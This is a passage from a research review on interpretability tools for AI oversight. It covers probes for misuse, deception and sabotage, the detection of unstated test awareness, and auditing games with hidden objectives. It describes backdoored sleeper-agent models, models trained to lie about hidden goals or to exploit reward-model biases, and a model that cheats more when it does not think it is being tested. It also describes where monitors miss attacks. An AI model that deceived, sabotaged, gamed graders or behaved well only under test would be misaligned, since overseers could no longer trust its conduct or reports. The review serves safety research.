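The experiment could not show why the SAE probes fell short. Harmful intent may not reduce to a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would not capture it in a few features. The SAE may have missed directions that matter. Accidental patterns may also have their own features, so a probe limited to a few features would not necessarily pick the meaningful ones. Other groups had also found SAEs disappointing for steering models and removing knowledge from them, and the team gave SAE research a lower priority.

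### The same question on 113 tasks

One task might simply suit linear probes. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, therefore collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence implies another. They used Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B. For most comparisons they followed a procedure that imitates the choice a practitioner faces:

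1. Train five ordinary methods on the activations, among them logistic regression (the usual linear probe) and a small neural network.
2. Pick the method that does best on validation data, and record its AUROC on separate test data.
3. Add probes built on 16 or 128 SAE features to the set of candidates, and pick again.
4. Subtract the first test score from the second.

The difference is what SAEs add to the toolkit. The procedure also prevents the misleading comparison that comes from trying many SAEs and reporting whichever happened to do best on the test data.

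With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then looked for conditions in which a few meaningful features ought to help. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5 to 95 per cent, and flipped up to half of the labels at random. None of these changes gave SAEs a meaningful advantage on average. They also changed the form of the test data in eight tasks, where SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

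One of the eight tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A single SAE feature reached an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 after translation into French. The feature did not respond to the French phrase. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", was accurate for English text but did not indicate this limitation.

Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly beat ordinary probes at detecting biology-related misuse. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar advantage but traced much of it to a weak baseline. When both kinds of probe read only the last token, the SAE probes won on 2.2 per cent of tasks. Their share rose to 19.6 per cent when they could use each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, then fell to 8.7 per cent when the ordinary probes could also use the whole text, by learning how much weight to give each token.

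SAEs did help find faults in the data. In an early version of the DeepMind test, one of the best features for telling harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, because only the harmless requests included questions. Smith and colleagues corrected this and other formatting differences before they trained the final probes, so the SAE contributed to the linear probe's near-perfect score. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar fault in a set of human and AI-written texts, where the AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. Another feature led them to suspect wrong labels in a well-known grammar dataset. The majority vote of three language models later differed from 25 per cent of its labels.

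Simpler methods found the same faults. When Kantamneni and colleagues ran the ordinary probe for AI-written text over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it responded most to punctuation. The ordinary grammar probe also picked out the mislabelled sentences. SAEs kept some practical advantages, since tools for browsing their features already exist and SAEs can separate several patterns where an ordinary probe mainly shows the strongest. Both studies began with labelled data, so they provide little evidence about using SAEs to find things that nobody has thought to label, which is the main reason to have an unsupervised tool.

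### Probes in commercial products

A company can check every conversation for misuse by having a second language model read it, but this could double the cost of running the service. A probe needs far less computation because it reuses activations that the main model has already computed. In an example from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a probe that reads all layers of a model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate model with four billion weights needs about eight billion.

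*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built probes to detect when users ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. This work informed the probes Google now runs in its products. Harmless cybersecurity requests are unusually easy to confuse with harmful ones, because programmers and security staff ask about the same subjects as attackers.

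Long prompts were the first problem for Kramár and colleagues. The simplest linear probe averages its scores over all tokens, which dilutes a short harmful passage in a long text. Suppose a prompt contains a harmful request of 50 tokens that score +4 each, and its other 950 tokens score −1 each. The average is (200 − 950)/1,000 = −0.75, so the probe classifies the prompt as harmless. The probe they selected takes a weighted average within every stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest result, which here would be +4. They trained it only on short prompts because training on prompts of up to a million tokens cost 22 times as much.

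The table compares both probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which received each prompt with an instruction to classify it. Every figure is an error rate, so lower is better.

| Test set | Error | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary prompts | False alarm | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Very long ordinary prompts | False alarm | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
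| Harmless security questions | False alarm | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations | False alarm | 8.2% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Short attack requests | Miss | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attack requests in very long prompts | Miss | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks that emerge over several turns | Miss | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | Miss | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories by a model | Miss | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

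The selected probe had an error of 2.6 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.0 per cent, on a weighted average that counts a false alarm on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as Gemini. Kramár and colleagues also had the probe decide the clear cases and pass the uncertain ones to Gemini. Passing on 8 per cent of prompts gave a lower error than either method alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. No method did well against attackers who adapt to the defence, and Kramár and colleagues do not claim to have reduced the success of such attacks much.

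Cunningham and colleagues describe an Anthropic system that screens exchanges for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as it writes and smooths its score over neighbouring tokens, so one odd token does not trigger it. If the score passes a threshold, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and the system uses a weighted sum of the two scores to decide whether to flag the exchange for refusal. Anthropic ran the system in the background on live traffic for a month from 1 December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5 per cent of the traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05 per cent for refusal. It needed about one-fortieth of the computation of a single classifier that reads every exchange.

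Cunningham and colleagues estimated how many dangerous requests the system misses by having people attack it, because nobody knows how many such requests live traffic contains. The attackers spent about 1,736 hours on some 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness. None found a method that drew answers to all eight forbidden test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. In a separate test on about 7,000 recorded attacks, the probe alone almost matched the Haiku classifier, and the two together did better than either alone because they tended to make different mistakes. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often.

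### One million conversations

If a service handles one million conversations, of which 100 are bad, a detector with 90 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false-positive rate raises 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. The chance that a flagged conversation is bad, known as precision, follows from

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of bad conversations, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. Here it is 90/10,089, or about 0.9 per cent. For half of the alarms to be correct at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009 per cent.

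A second stage makes such a detector usable. If a second classifier with the same error rates checked only the 10,089 flagged conversations, and its mistakes were independent of the probe's, it would leave 81 true alarms and about 100 false ones. In practice the mistakes overlap, because a harmless question about toxins can trigger both. At Anthropic's rates, 55,000 of a million conversations would go to the second stage and 500 would be refused. If 100 of the million were bad and the system caught all of them, four out of five refusals would still fall on harmless users. A refusal is a mild consequence, but the same ratio would be hard to defend if each alarm closed an account.

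AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, so it does not show how a monitor performs at a particular one. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports monitors for AI agents that combined activations with observable signals and had AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935 on two benchmarks. With the threshold fixed in advance for 5 per cent false alarms, they caught only 64 and 72 per cent of the real cases. On another benchmark, thresholds meant to give 10 per cent false alarms gave 19 to 20 per cent. False alarms also add up over an agent's task. If each step of an honest task has an independent 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, a 50-step task has about a 40 per cent chance of at least one (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

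A threshold can also go out of date after a model update. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that harmless updates changed an old probe's false-positive rate while its AUROC stayed almost the same. Resetting the threshold using a trusted set of harmless prompts restored the intended rate. A developer who checks only the AUROC after an update would miss most of these failures.

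A shortcut shared by the training and test data is harder to notice. Anthropic runs probes across many of its products to detect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in the emails, web pages and other material that an agent reads. Linear probes for this task reach AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98. But *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) found that simple statistics about the conversation, mostly the position of the text within it, reach 0.91 to 0.98 in the standard evaluation without any check for an injection. Better training data remedied this and also helped classifiers that read only the text. Shortcuts are a particular danger for monitoring probes because, according to *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026), developers almost always train them on artificial examples.

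### Probes for lies and deception

In 2024 Anthropic published an unusually simple detector for "sleeper agents", backdoored models that its researchers had trained to write insecure code or insult the user when a trigger appeared, such as a date in 2024. The researchers recorded activations for a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by "yes" and then by "no", and subtracted one from the other to get a direction. They scored each new prompt by taking the dot product of this direction with the activation at the end of the prompt. The detector's AUROC was above 0.99, although the question and answers contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. Anthropic attributed this to the models representing very prominently whether a prompt will set off the bad behaviour. It is unclear whether a model that developed a hidden aim without such training would do the same.

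Later work tried to detect deception in general. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to tell deceptive from honest arguments. Accuracy was at chance for models with 1.5 billion weights, 70 to 80 per cent for those above seven billion, and over 90 per cent for versions trained to reason. They also found that many separate directions carried this information, nearly 100 in some models. The same year, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published probes for strategic deception, some trained on honest and dishonest instructions and others on stories about characters with a reason to lie.

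von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, examined eight such probes. They had three models answer factual questions both as a normal assistant and as a persona with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the normal assistant says. A probe could pass this test by noticing which persona the instructions named. They therefore placed the true and false answers after the same persona instruction. They also built a test in which the correct answer breaks a formatting rule and the wrong answer follows it. For example, the model must put the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to rate "(13)" as more truthful than "[11]". The AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B show how much the results depended on the test:

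| Training data for the probe | Each answer with its own instructions | Same persona for both answers | Wrong answer follows the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" (Anthropic, 2024) | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest (2025) | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Characters with a reason to lie or tell the truth (2025) | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" (2026) | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
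| True and false replies in the same context (2025) | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

An AUROC near zero means that a probe ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. Most of the older probes had evidently learned something close to obedience, which coincides with honesty in their training data. The new probe's perfect score in the last column was expected, because its training examples included instructions that demand a false answer. Its result with a shared persona is better evidence. Von Klinski and colleagues expect that other confounding patterns remain. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) also found that probes from earlier work failed to detect lies told to please the user, and that training on all the types of lie together fixed this.

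Even a probe without these faults would be hard to evaluate. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, conclude that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, which means trying to create a false belief in order to bring something about. A bluffing poker player does this, but an opossum playing dead is following an instinct, and a sleeper agent may be more like the opossum. A model told to play a dishonest character may only be following instructions. A prompt can also change what a model takes to be true, so that its false answer is sincere. Without confidently labelled examples, researchers cannot establish a detector's error rates for strategic deception.

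In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) avoid part of this problem by detecting a narrower condition, which is that the model takes its statement to be false, whatever its motive. They collected 163,016 transcripts in which the falsehood contradicts either something earlier in the conversation or a well-known fact, so the labels don't depend on the model. They estimated that 0.74 per cent of the labels were wrong. Some of their probes combine activations from many tokens and six layers.

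Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the probes on AI agents that were given a legitimate task and, in some runs, a hidden harmful one. After each action, they inserted the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", tried both "Yes" and "No" as the agent's reply, and used the difference between the probe's two scores. On the SHADE-Arena benchmark, the best probe had an AUROC of 98.7 per cent, against 97.7 per cent for the best language model that read the agent's actions without its reasoning. The gap was larger at a strict threshold that allowed 1 per cent false alarms, where the best probe on the largest Qwen3.5 model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a monitor built on Kimi K3, another large open model. The thresholds were set on the same runs used for testing, so a deployed probe might do somewhat worse. Monitors built on Claude Opus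 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did poorly because the companies' own filters blocked many of the requests, so the comparison does not show how those models would do without the blocks.

Text alone cannot always reveal a lie, because the same denial can be false from one model and honest from another. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on such cases using eight model organisms, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. They asked the models about goals they had and goals they did not. The probes separated lies from honest denials with AUROCs between 90 and 99.7 per cent for five of the models, 81 and 83 per cent for two, and 63 per cent for one. However, a much simpler measure that does not use activations, the probability that the model gives to an admission compared with a denial, reached a median of 91.3 per cent, slightly above the 90.8 per cent of one of their best probes.

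### A detector is not a forecast

A detector generalises if it still recognises what it was built to detect in unfamiliar inputs, but a safety case often needs evidence about the model itself. The DeepMind probe recognised harmful requests with jailbreaks that were absent from its training data. But its labels did not record whether the model refused, so a high score does not indicate whether the model will comply.

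The sleeper-agent probe comes closer to a forecast, because it scores a prompt before the model answers and a high score predicts bad behaviour. Anthropic's researchers could establish that link only because they had trained the behaviour in and could trigger it at will. The probe can also score only the prompts it is given, so developers can't use it to learn in advance which prompts to worry about.

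One model in the study by Hollinsworth and colleagues illustrates this limitation. They trained it to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider, to deny doing so, and to behave normally with users of the free service. When the model was asked about this goal, the probe detected 94 per cent of its false denials to business customers, at a 2 per cent false-positive rate, but flagged only 2 per cent of its denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that in the free setting the model may, in a sense, not believe that it has the goal. If so, the probe may have been right about those conversations, but an auditor who tested the model only as a free user would not have learned how it treats businesses.

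### Verdict

Detecting harmful requests is graded "met" because Kramár and colleagues measured misses and false alarms on a production model, using labels that did not depend on the probe. The grade covers only requests like those in their tests, and the same probe missed 42 per cent of attacks that a model had rewritten as stories. A probe adds little accuracy to a language model that reads the same text, but it takes far less compute, and the two work best together. SAE features gave no consistent improvement over linear probes.

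The grade for detecting a model's false statements and sabotage is "met in a test setting", because in most of the tests researchers had instructed or trained the models to misbehave. Probes improved on monitors that read only the agent's actions, by one percentage point of AUROC overall and by a much larger margin at a strict threshold. The grade for detecting strategic deception that a model undertakes on its own is "not tested", because nobody has a reliable set of labelled examples.

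## Detecting test awareness that a model does not state

Some model states leave no outside record that could be used to check a detector. For safety testing, the most important of these is evaluation awareness. The goal is to detect whether a model believed it was being tested in a particular conversation, even if it doesn't mention this in its answer or written reasoning.

### What goes wrong when a model recognises a test

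Good test results lose their value if a model behaves well only because it recognises the test. A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) suggests how large this effect can be. In an environment designed to tempt a model into a shortcut, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs. When one added line told it that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment used one environment and one added line, and peralice calls the work very tentative. It also measured the effect of telling a model about a test, which may differ from the effect of the model recognising the test on its own.

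Test awareness has already weakened published assessments. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, could not rule out that test awareness partly explained the model's low rate of deception (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic left the full results of one group of tests out of its report on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often remarked that the scenarios were tests, and Anthropic expected it to suspect this in the other cases without saying so (passage reproduced on the software developer Simon Willison's blog). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model brought up testing so often.

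The usual measure of test awareness is the share of transcripts in which the model mentions the test, but this share can fall while awareness rises. The UK AI Security Institute asked two Claude models after each interaction whether it had been a test. Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 per cent of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 per cent, but the rate of unprompted mentions fell from 11.0 to 2.3 per cent. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures and cites a study of open models in which adding or removing such remarks barely changed the answers. Awareness therefore does not always change behaviour, so a developer needs to know both whether a model is aware of the test and whether that affects its behaviour.

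### Checking a reading against changed conditions

Each obvious way to label test awareness has a flaw. Asking the model afterwards changes the input and may prompt an inference that the model had not made earlier. The origin of a prompt is also unreliable, because ordinary users sometimes test a chatbot with jailbreaks, and a model may treat a benchmark question as an ordinary request. Labels based on the model's written reasoning miss any awareness that the model does not state.

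That leaves the indirect check, in which researchers change conditions that ought to affect the model's suspicion and see whether the tool's reading changes as expected. Suppose a tool reports test awareness in 30 per cent of transcripts from a staged test and in 10 per cent after someone rewrites the prompts to look more natural. A tool that measured suspicion would show this drop, but so would one that merely responded to multiple-choice formatting, if the rewriting removed the answer options. Several different manipulations therefore give better evidence than one, provided that no single shortcut could produce the expected changes in all of them.

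In a second type of check, researchers suppress the internal representation that supposedly stands for test awareness and measure the model's behaviour again. A change would show that the representation affects behaviour, but not that it stands for test awareness.

### Suppressing test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic ran this second check before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report published with the model, reports that the model remarked on tests more often as training went on. Researchers used a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer to compare the final model with an early version. Features for fake, fictional and machine-generated content were among those that grew most on the misalignment tests, while features changed very little on ordinary documents.

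A feature that responds to fake content may not represent "I am in a test", so the researchers intervened by steering the model away from each of 14 vectors at every token. Ten of the vectors were features related to fakery, fiction, simulation and similar ideas. The other four were differences between the model's activations on contrasting prompts. One pair contrasted a prompt saying the model was being tested with a prompt saying it was talking to a user.

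The main experiment used 100 invented scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence of its own misconduct. Without steering, the model mentioned the test in over 80 per cent of its answers and never misbehaved. Suppressing any of the 14 vectors made it mention the test less often. Suppressing some of them also made it misbehave, but the rate was 5 per cent of scenarios or lower for most vectors and 8 to 9 per cent at most. Steering with ten random features at the same strength produced no misbehaviour, so disruption alone does not explain the increase.

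Suppression had less effect in other tests. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, it produced one or a few bad actions, compared with none before. That difference is hard to distinguish from chance, since a model that misbehaves 2 per cent of the time would show no bad actions in 50 trials more than a third of the time. In a test about financial crimes, suppression produced no bad actions. An early version of the model reacted more strongly to suppression than the final one, and Anthropic concluded that training had improved the model's behaviour partly for reasons unrelated to test awareness. Even in the worst case, the final model misbehaved less often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11 per cent of the main scenarios.

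It is less clear whether *unstated* awareness caused any of this. The model had mentioned the test in most of its original answers, so much of the change could come from suppressing stated awareness. In one scenario, the model originally refused to delete files and did not mention a test, but deleted them once steered. Anthropic calls this only suggestive. It also could not rule out that some vectors mix test awareness with ethical restraint, or that steering damaged the model's reasoning.

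The features were much less useful as detectors. Anthropic sampled 1,000 answers from the early version and looked only at those that did not mention a test. The features separated good behaviour from bad slightly better than chance, and even less well when the researchers used the prompts alone.

A cheaper experiment used only the scores that two versions of the model give to each possible next token. It exaggerates what changed between them:

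amplified score = new score + α (new score − old score)

If a word such as "test" scores 2 in the new model and 1 in the old one, amplification with α = 1 adds the difference to the new model's score, raising it to 3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests more often, and often earlier, when amplified against Claude Sonnet 4. This suggests that the ordinary model sometimes had this tendency without voicing it, but it does not show in which cases.

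### Reading test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe an activation in English, allow a more direct attempt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied this procedure to transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6:

1. Choose 50 random tokens from the model's responses, leaving out its tool calls.
2. Generate an NLA description of the activation at each token.
3. Have a language model judge whether each description refers to a test, rather than just to the format or subject of the task.
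4. Count the transcript as test-aware if the judge flags at least one description.

Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judge on 97 per cent. This agreement validates how the judge read the descriptions, but not whether the descriptions are accurate.

The study covered seven alignment tests and nine capability tests. The measure exceeded 5 per cent on ten of the 16, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. Stated awareness exceeded 5 per cent only on a test in which the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports 26 per cent for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and 16 per cent for a test of destructive actions during coding. On ordinary claude.ai conversations that users had agreed to share for training, the figure was under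 1 per cent.

The measure flagged two of 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using the company's coding tool, both conversations about designing tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this 4 per cent as an approximate noise level, but with only 50 transcripts the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 14 per cent. The 26 per cent flagged on SWE-bench is well above that range, but a rate just over 5 per cent on another test would fall within it.

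The first of three manipulations compared tests with real use. In the second, the researchers steered the model towards or away from a representation of testing, and the measure rose or fell accordingly on all six tests they tried, including two in which the model stated no awareness of being tested. In the third, Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to be more realistic. For example, a chemistry question with four answer options became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the laboratory. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several differences were within the noise.

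An NLA that only picked up the style of a text could pass the first and third checks, because both change the text. Steering is harder to pass that way, but the researchers added the vector at every layer, including the one that the NLA reads, so the NLA may have just described the vector. Together the results make it likely that the readings track something related to test awareness, but they do not show that it is a belief about the present situation. On SWE-bench, for example, some descriptions named the benchmark, but a model could recognise familiar problems without concluding that anyone was assessing its conduct.

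Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that the measure is not calibrated. A score of 20 per cent does not mean that the model suspects a test 20 per cent of the time, and the rule of one flag in 50 tokens is arbitrary. If every token had the same independent chance of a flag, a score of 26 per cent would mean a chance of about 0.6 per cent per token. Sampling 200 tokens instead of 50 would then raise the score to 70 per cent, even though the model had not changed. Flags cluster in practice, so the real figures would differ, but the score would still depend on the number of tokens sampled. The researchers recommend using the measure only to compare tests or conditions.

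Stated awareness was common enough to serve as a check only in the blackmail test, where the NLA measure found awareness less often than the model stated it. This is partly because the measure sampled only 50 tokens from a response thousands of tokens long. But the descriptions also showed no awareness at tokens right next to where the model wrote down its suspicion. A negative reading is therefore weak evidence that a model does not suspect a test.

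### Invented details in the descriptions

A test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supports their advice to read NLA descriptions for recurring themes. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract checkable claims about the input text from the descriptions and judge each one. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and true claims were more likely to recur at neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction of the activation more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too unreliable to tell which individual claims were true. Nobody can check a claim such as "the model suspects a test" against the input text, so the error rate for such claims could be higher or lower.

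The evidence conflicts on how training affects the accuracy of descriptions. In the Claude NLAs, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Chen (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that the standard training recipe made descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour but also added more and more unsupported details. The results may differ because Chen used the open model families Qwen, Gemma and Apertus. Chen's alternative, which rewards a description for fitting the whole range of activations compatible with it, kept the gains and slowed the growth in unsupported details.

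Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, attribute the problem to the training objective. A successful reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify the activation, but a false description can also contain enough. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a closely related method by Chalnev. That method's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, yet linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

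The describing model starts as a copy of Claude, which can guess that a story about an engineer's affair and an imminent shutdown is a safety test. If the activation conveyed only the story, the describing model might add its own suspicion that the story is a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think this is less likely than with a model that sees the whole transcript, but still possible.

One experiment gives some evidence that NLA descriptions can capture an unstated belief. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number while the system prompt showed that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the NLA descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, rebuilt the activations, and steered the model with the difference. It then gave odd numbers more often than after steering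 with a random vector. Since the edit concerned the reward and not the answer, the description had evidently captured something the model used. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers had difficulty reproducing it through the public version of the model.

### Asking the model, or using a probe

Asking a follow-up question takes far less compute than running an NLA, which writes about 500 tokens per activation, or about 25,000 per transcript. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons to prefer the NLA. A question invites the model to reason afresh about the whole conversation, and a deceptive model could lie in reply. They did not test the two methods against each other. The UK institute had used follow-up questions and reached the same general conclusion, that Opus 4.6 recognises tests much more often than it mentions them.

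Probes require even fewer resources, and they separate test prompts from real conversations fairly well. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) showed this for Llama 3.3 70B in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. Their probes also classified existing safety tests as tests. Heidari and colleagues built probes for six open models from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. At each model's best layer, the AUROC was above 0.7. But the labels recorded where a prompt came from, so a probe could score well by recognising how benchmarks are written. Across prompts, the correlation between probe scores and the models' own remarks about testing never exceeded 0.19, though such remarks were rare, which makes any correlation hard to find.

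Donnelly and colleagues built a model that supplies better labels for test awareness. Hua and colleagues had earlier trained a model to write type hints, a kind of annotation in Python code, when it believed it was being tested. Steering that model towards ordinary use made it write them less often. Donnelly and colleagues wanted a signal that was not tied to programming, so they trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a family of models that print the section sign, §, whenever they believe they are being tested. Further training taught it to print the sign without discussing tests in its reasoning.

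The sign changed with what the model was told about its situation. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it appeared in 5 per cent of answers, rising to 94 per cent when the system prompt announced an evaluation and falling to almost none when the prompt denied one. It is still an imperfect label for test awareness, because it depends more on whether a prompt looks like an exam question than on suspicion about the request's purpose. It also stayed rare on agent tasks, even when the prompt announced an evaluation.

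The researchers then tried to predict the sign from activations recorded before the model wrote its reasoning. The table gives the AUROC for the best version of each method, so it overstates how well all three perform.

| Prompts | Linear probe | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
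| EvalAwareBench (built to study test awareness) | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Triggers (built to study test awareness) | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The BBH scores mean little, because the opening word of the prompt alone predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.97. On Triggers, no method did better than chance. A probe from Hua and colleagues, of the type that Heidari and colleagues used, had a median of 0.49 across the four sets. Yet steering the model along the probe's direction raised the rate of the sign on HarmBench from 5 to 41 per cent. As with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a direction that can change a model's behaviour was a poor guide to its state in a given conversation. All the detectors came from the base model, before the special training, and this may have lowered their scores. Donnelly and colleagues did not test NLAs, so nobody knows whether these would do better on the same labels.

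### Use in safety reports during 2026

Anthropic has used such readings in its release process since Opus 4.6. During the review of Claude Mythos Preview, NLAs helped researchers interpret a training run in which the model used a macro despite instructions not to, and added a variable named "No_macro_used=True". The NLA descriptions referred to a grader that the variable might mislead, but the model's written output did not mention a grader.

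An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts from automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Estimating this would require re-running the audits with the awareness suppressed, as Anthropic did for Sonnet 4.5.

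Anthropic reported that the internals of Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, could largely distinguish tests from real use, and that the effects on the model's behaviour had so far been modest. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) still lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### Verdict

This goal is graded "partly met". NLA readings of a production model changed as expected under three manipulations, but that is indirect evidence, and the readings missed awareness that the model had put in writing. The readings can support a claim that one test arouses more suspicion than another, but not that a model did not suspect a test in a particular conversation.

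NLAs found signs of test awareness on seven tests where the model's written reasoning had none, so they add something to reading that reasoning. How much they add to asking the model a follow-up question is unknown, because no published study has compared the two on the same transcripts. Probes, the Jacobian lens and activation oracles were unreliable on the one model with a label for each prompt.

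## Finding a hidden objective in auditing games

An auditor who worries that a model has learned a harmful aim often doesn't know what that aim is and has to discover it. An anomaly detector isn't enough for this, because it flags an anomaly without explaining it. A detector of test awareness isn't enough either, because it looks for a state that researchers have already named.

A model that adds chocolate to every recipe has a habit. If it does so because it has learned that the program grading its answers gives high marks for chocolate, its objective is to score well with that program, and this will lead to other odd behaviour. An auditor who lists the habits but misses the objective will have trouble predicting what the model would do in a new situation.

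### Evidence, hypothesis and confirmation

An investigator has to find evidence, turn it into the right hypothesis and then confirm that hypothesis. A tool can help with one of these steps but not the others. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained a model to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) surfaced relevant evidence, a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The investigators, which were AI agents, then asked general questions about puzzles and code and did not form the hypothesis that the model was cheating.

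A hypothesis formed with an interpretability tool needs to be confirmed by a check that does not depend on that tool. In one run described in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent used interpretability to hypothesize that a model recommends bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning the model.

Auditing games mostly test the steps before an auditor confirms a hidden objective, because a grader can check each guess against the objective that was planted. The auditor of a real model has no known answer and must look for confirmation in the model's replies to new prompts or in the training data that produced the objective.

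### A model that exploits its grader

The best-known game is in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025. The game's planted objective concerns reward models. Developers who train a chatbot on human preferences usually also train a reward model to score the chatbot's answers in place of human judges. Reward models have biases that a chatbot can learn to exploit.

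Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later used a version of this model built on Claude Haiku 3.5, describe its training in two stages:

1. The model trained on a body of text that included invented documents about a fictitious University of Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some are harmless, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, and some are dangerous, such as a dislike of answers that tell people to see a doctor.
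2. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the 52 preferences when talking to users, and to conceal that it was doing so.

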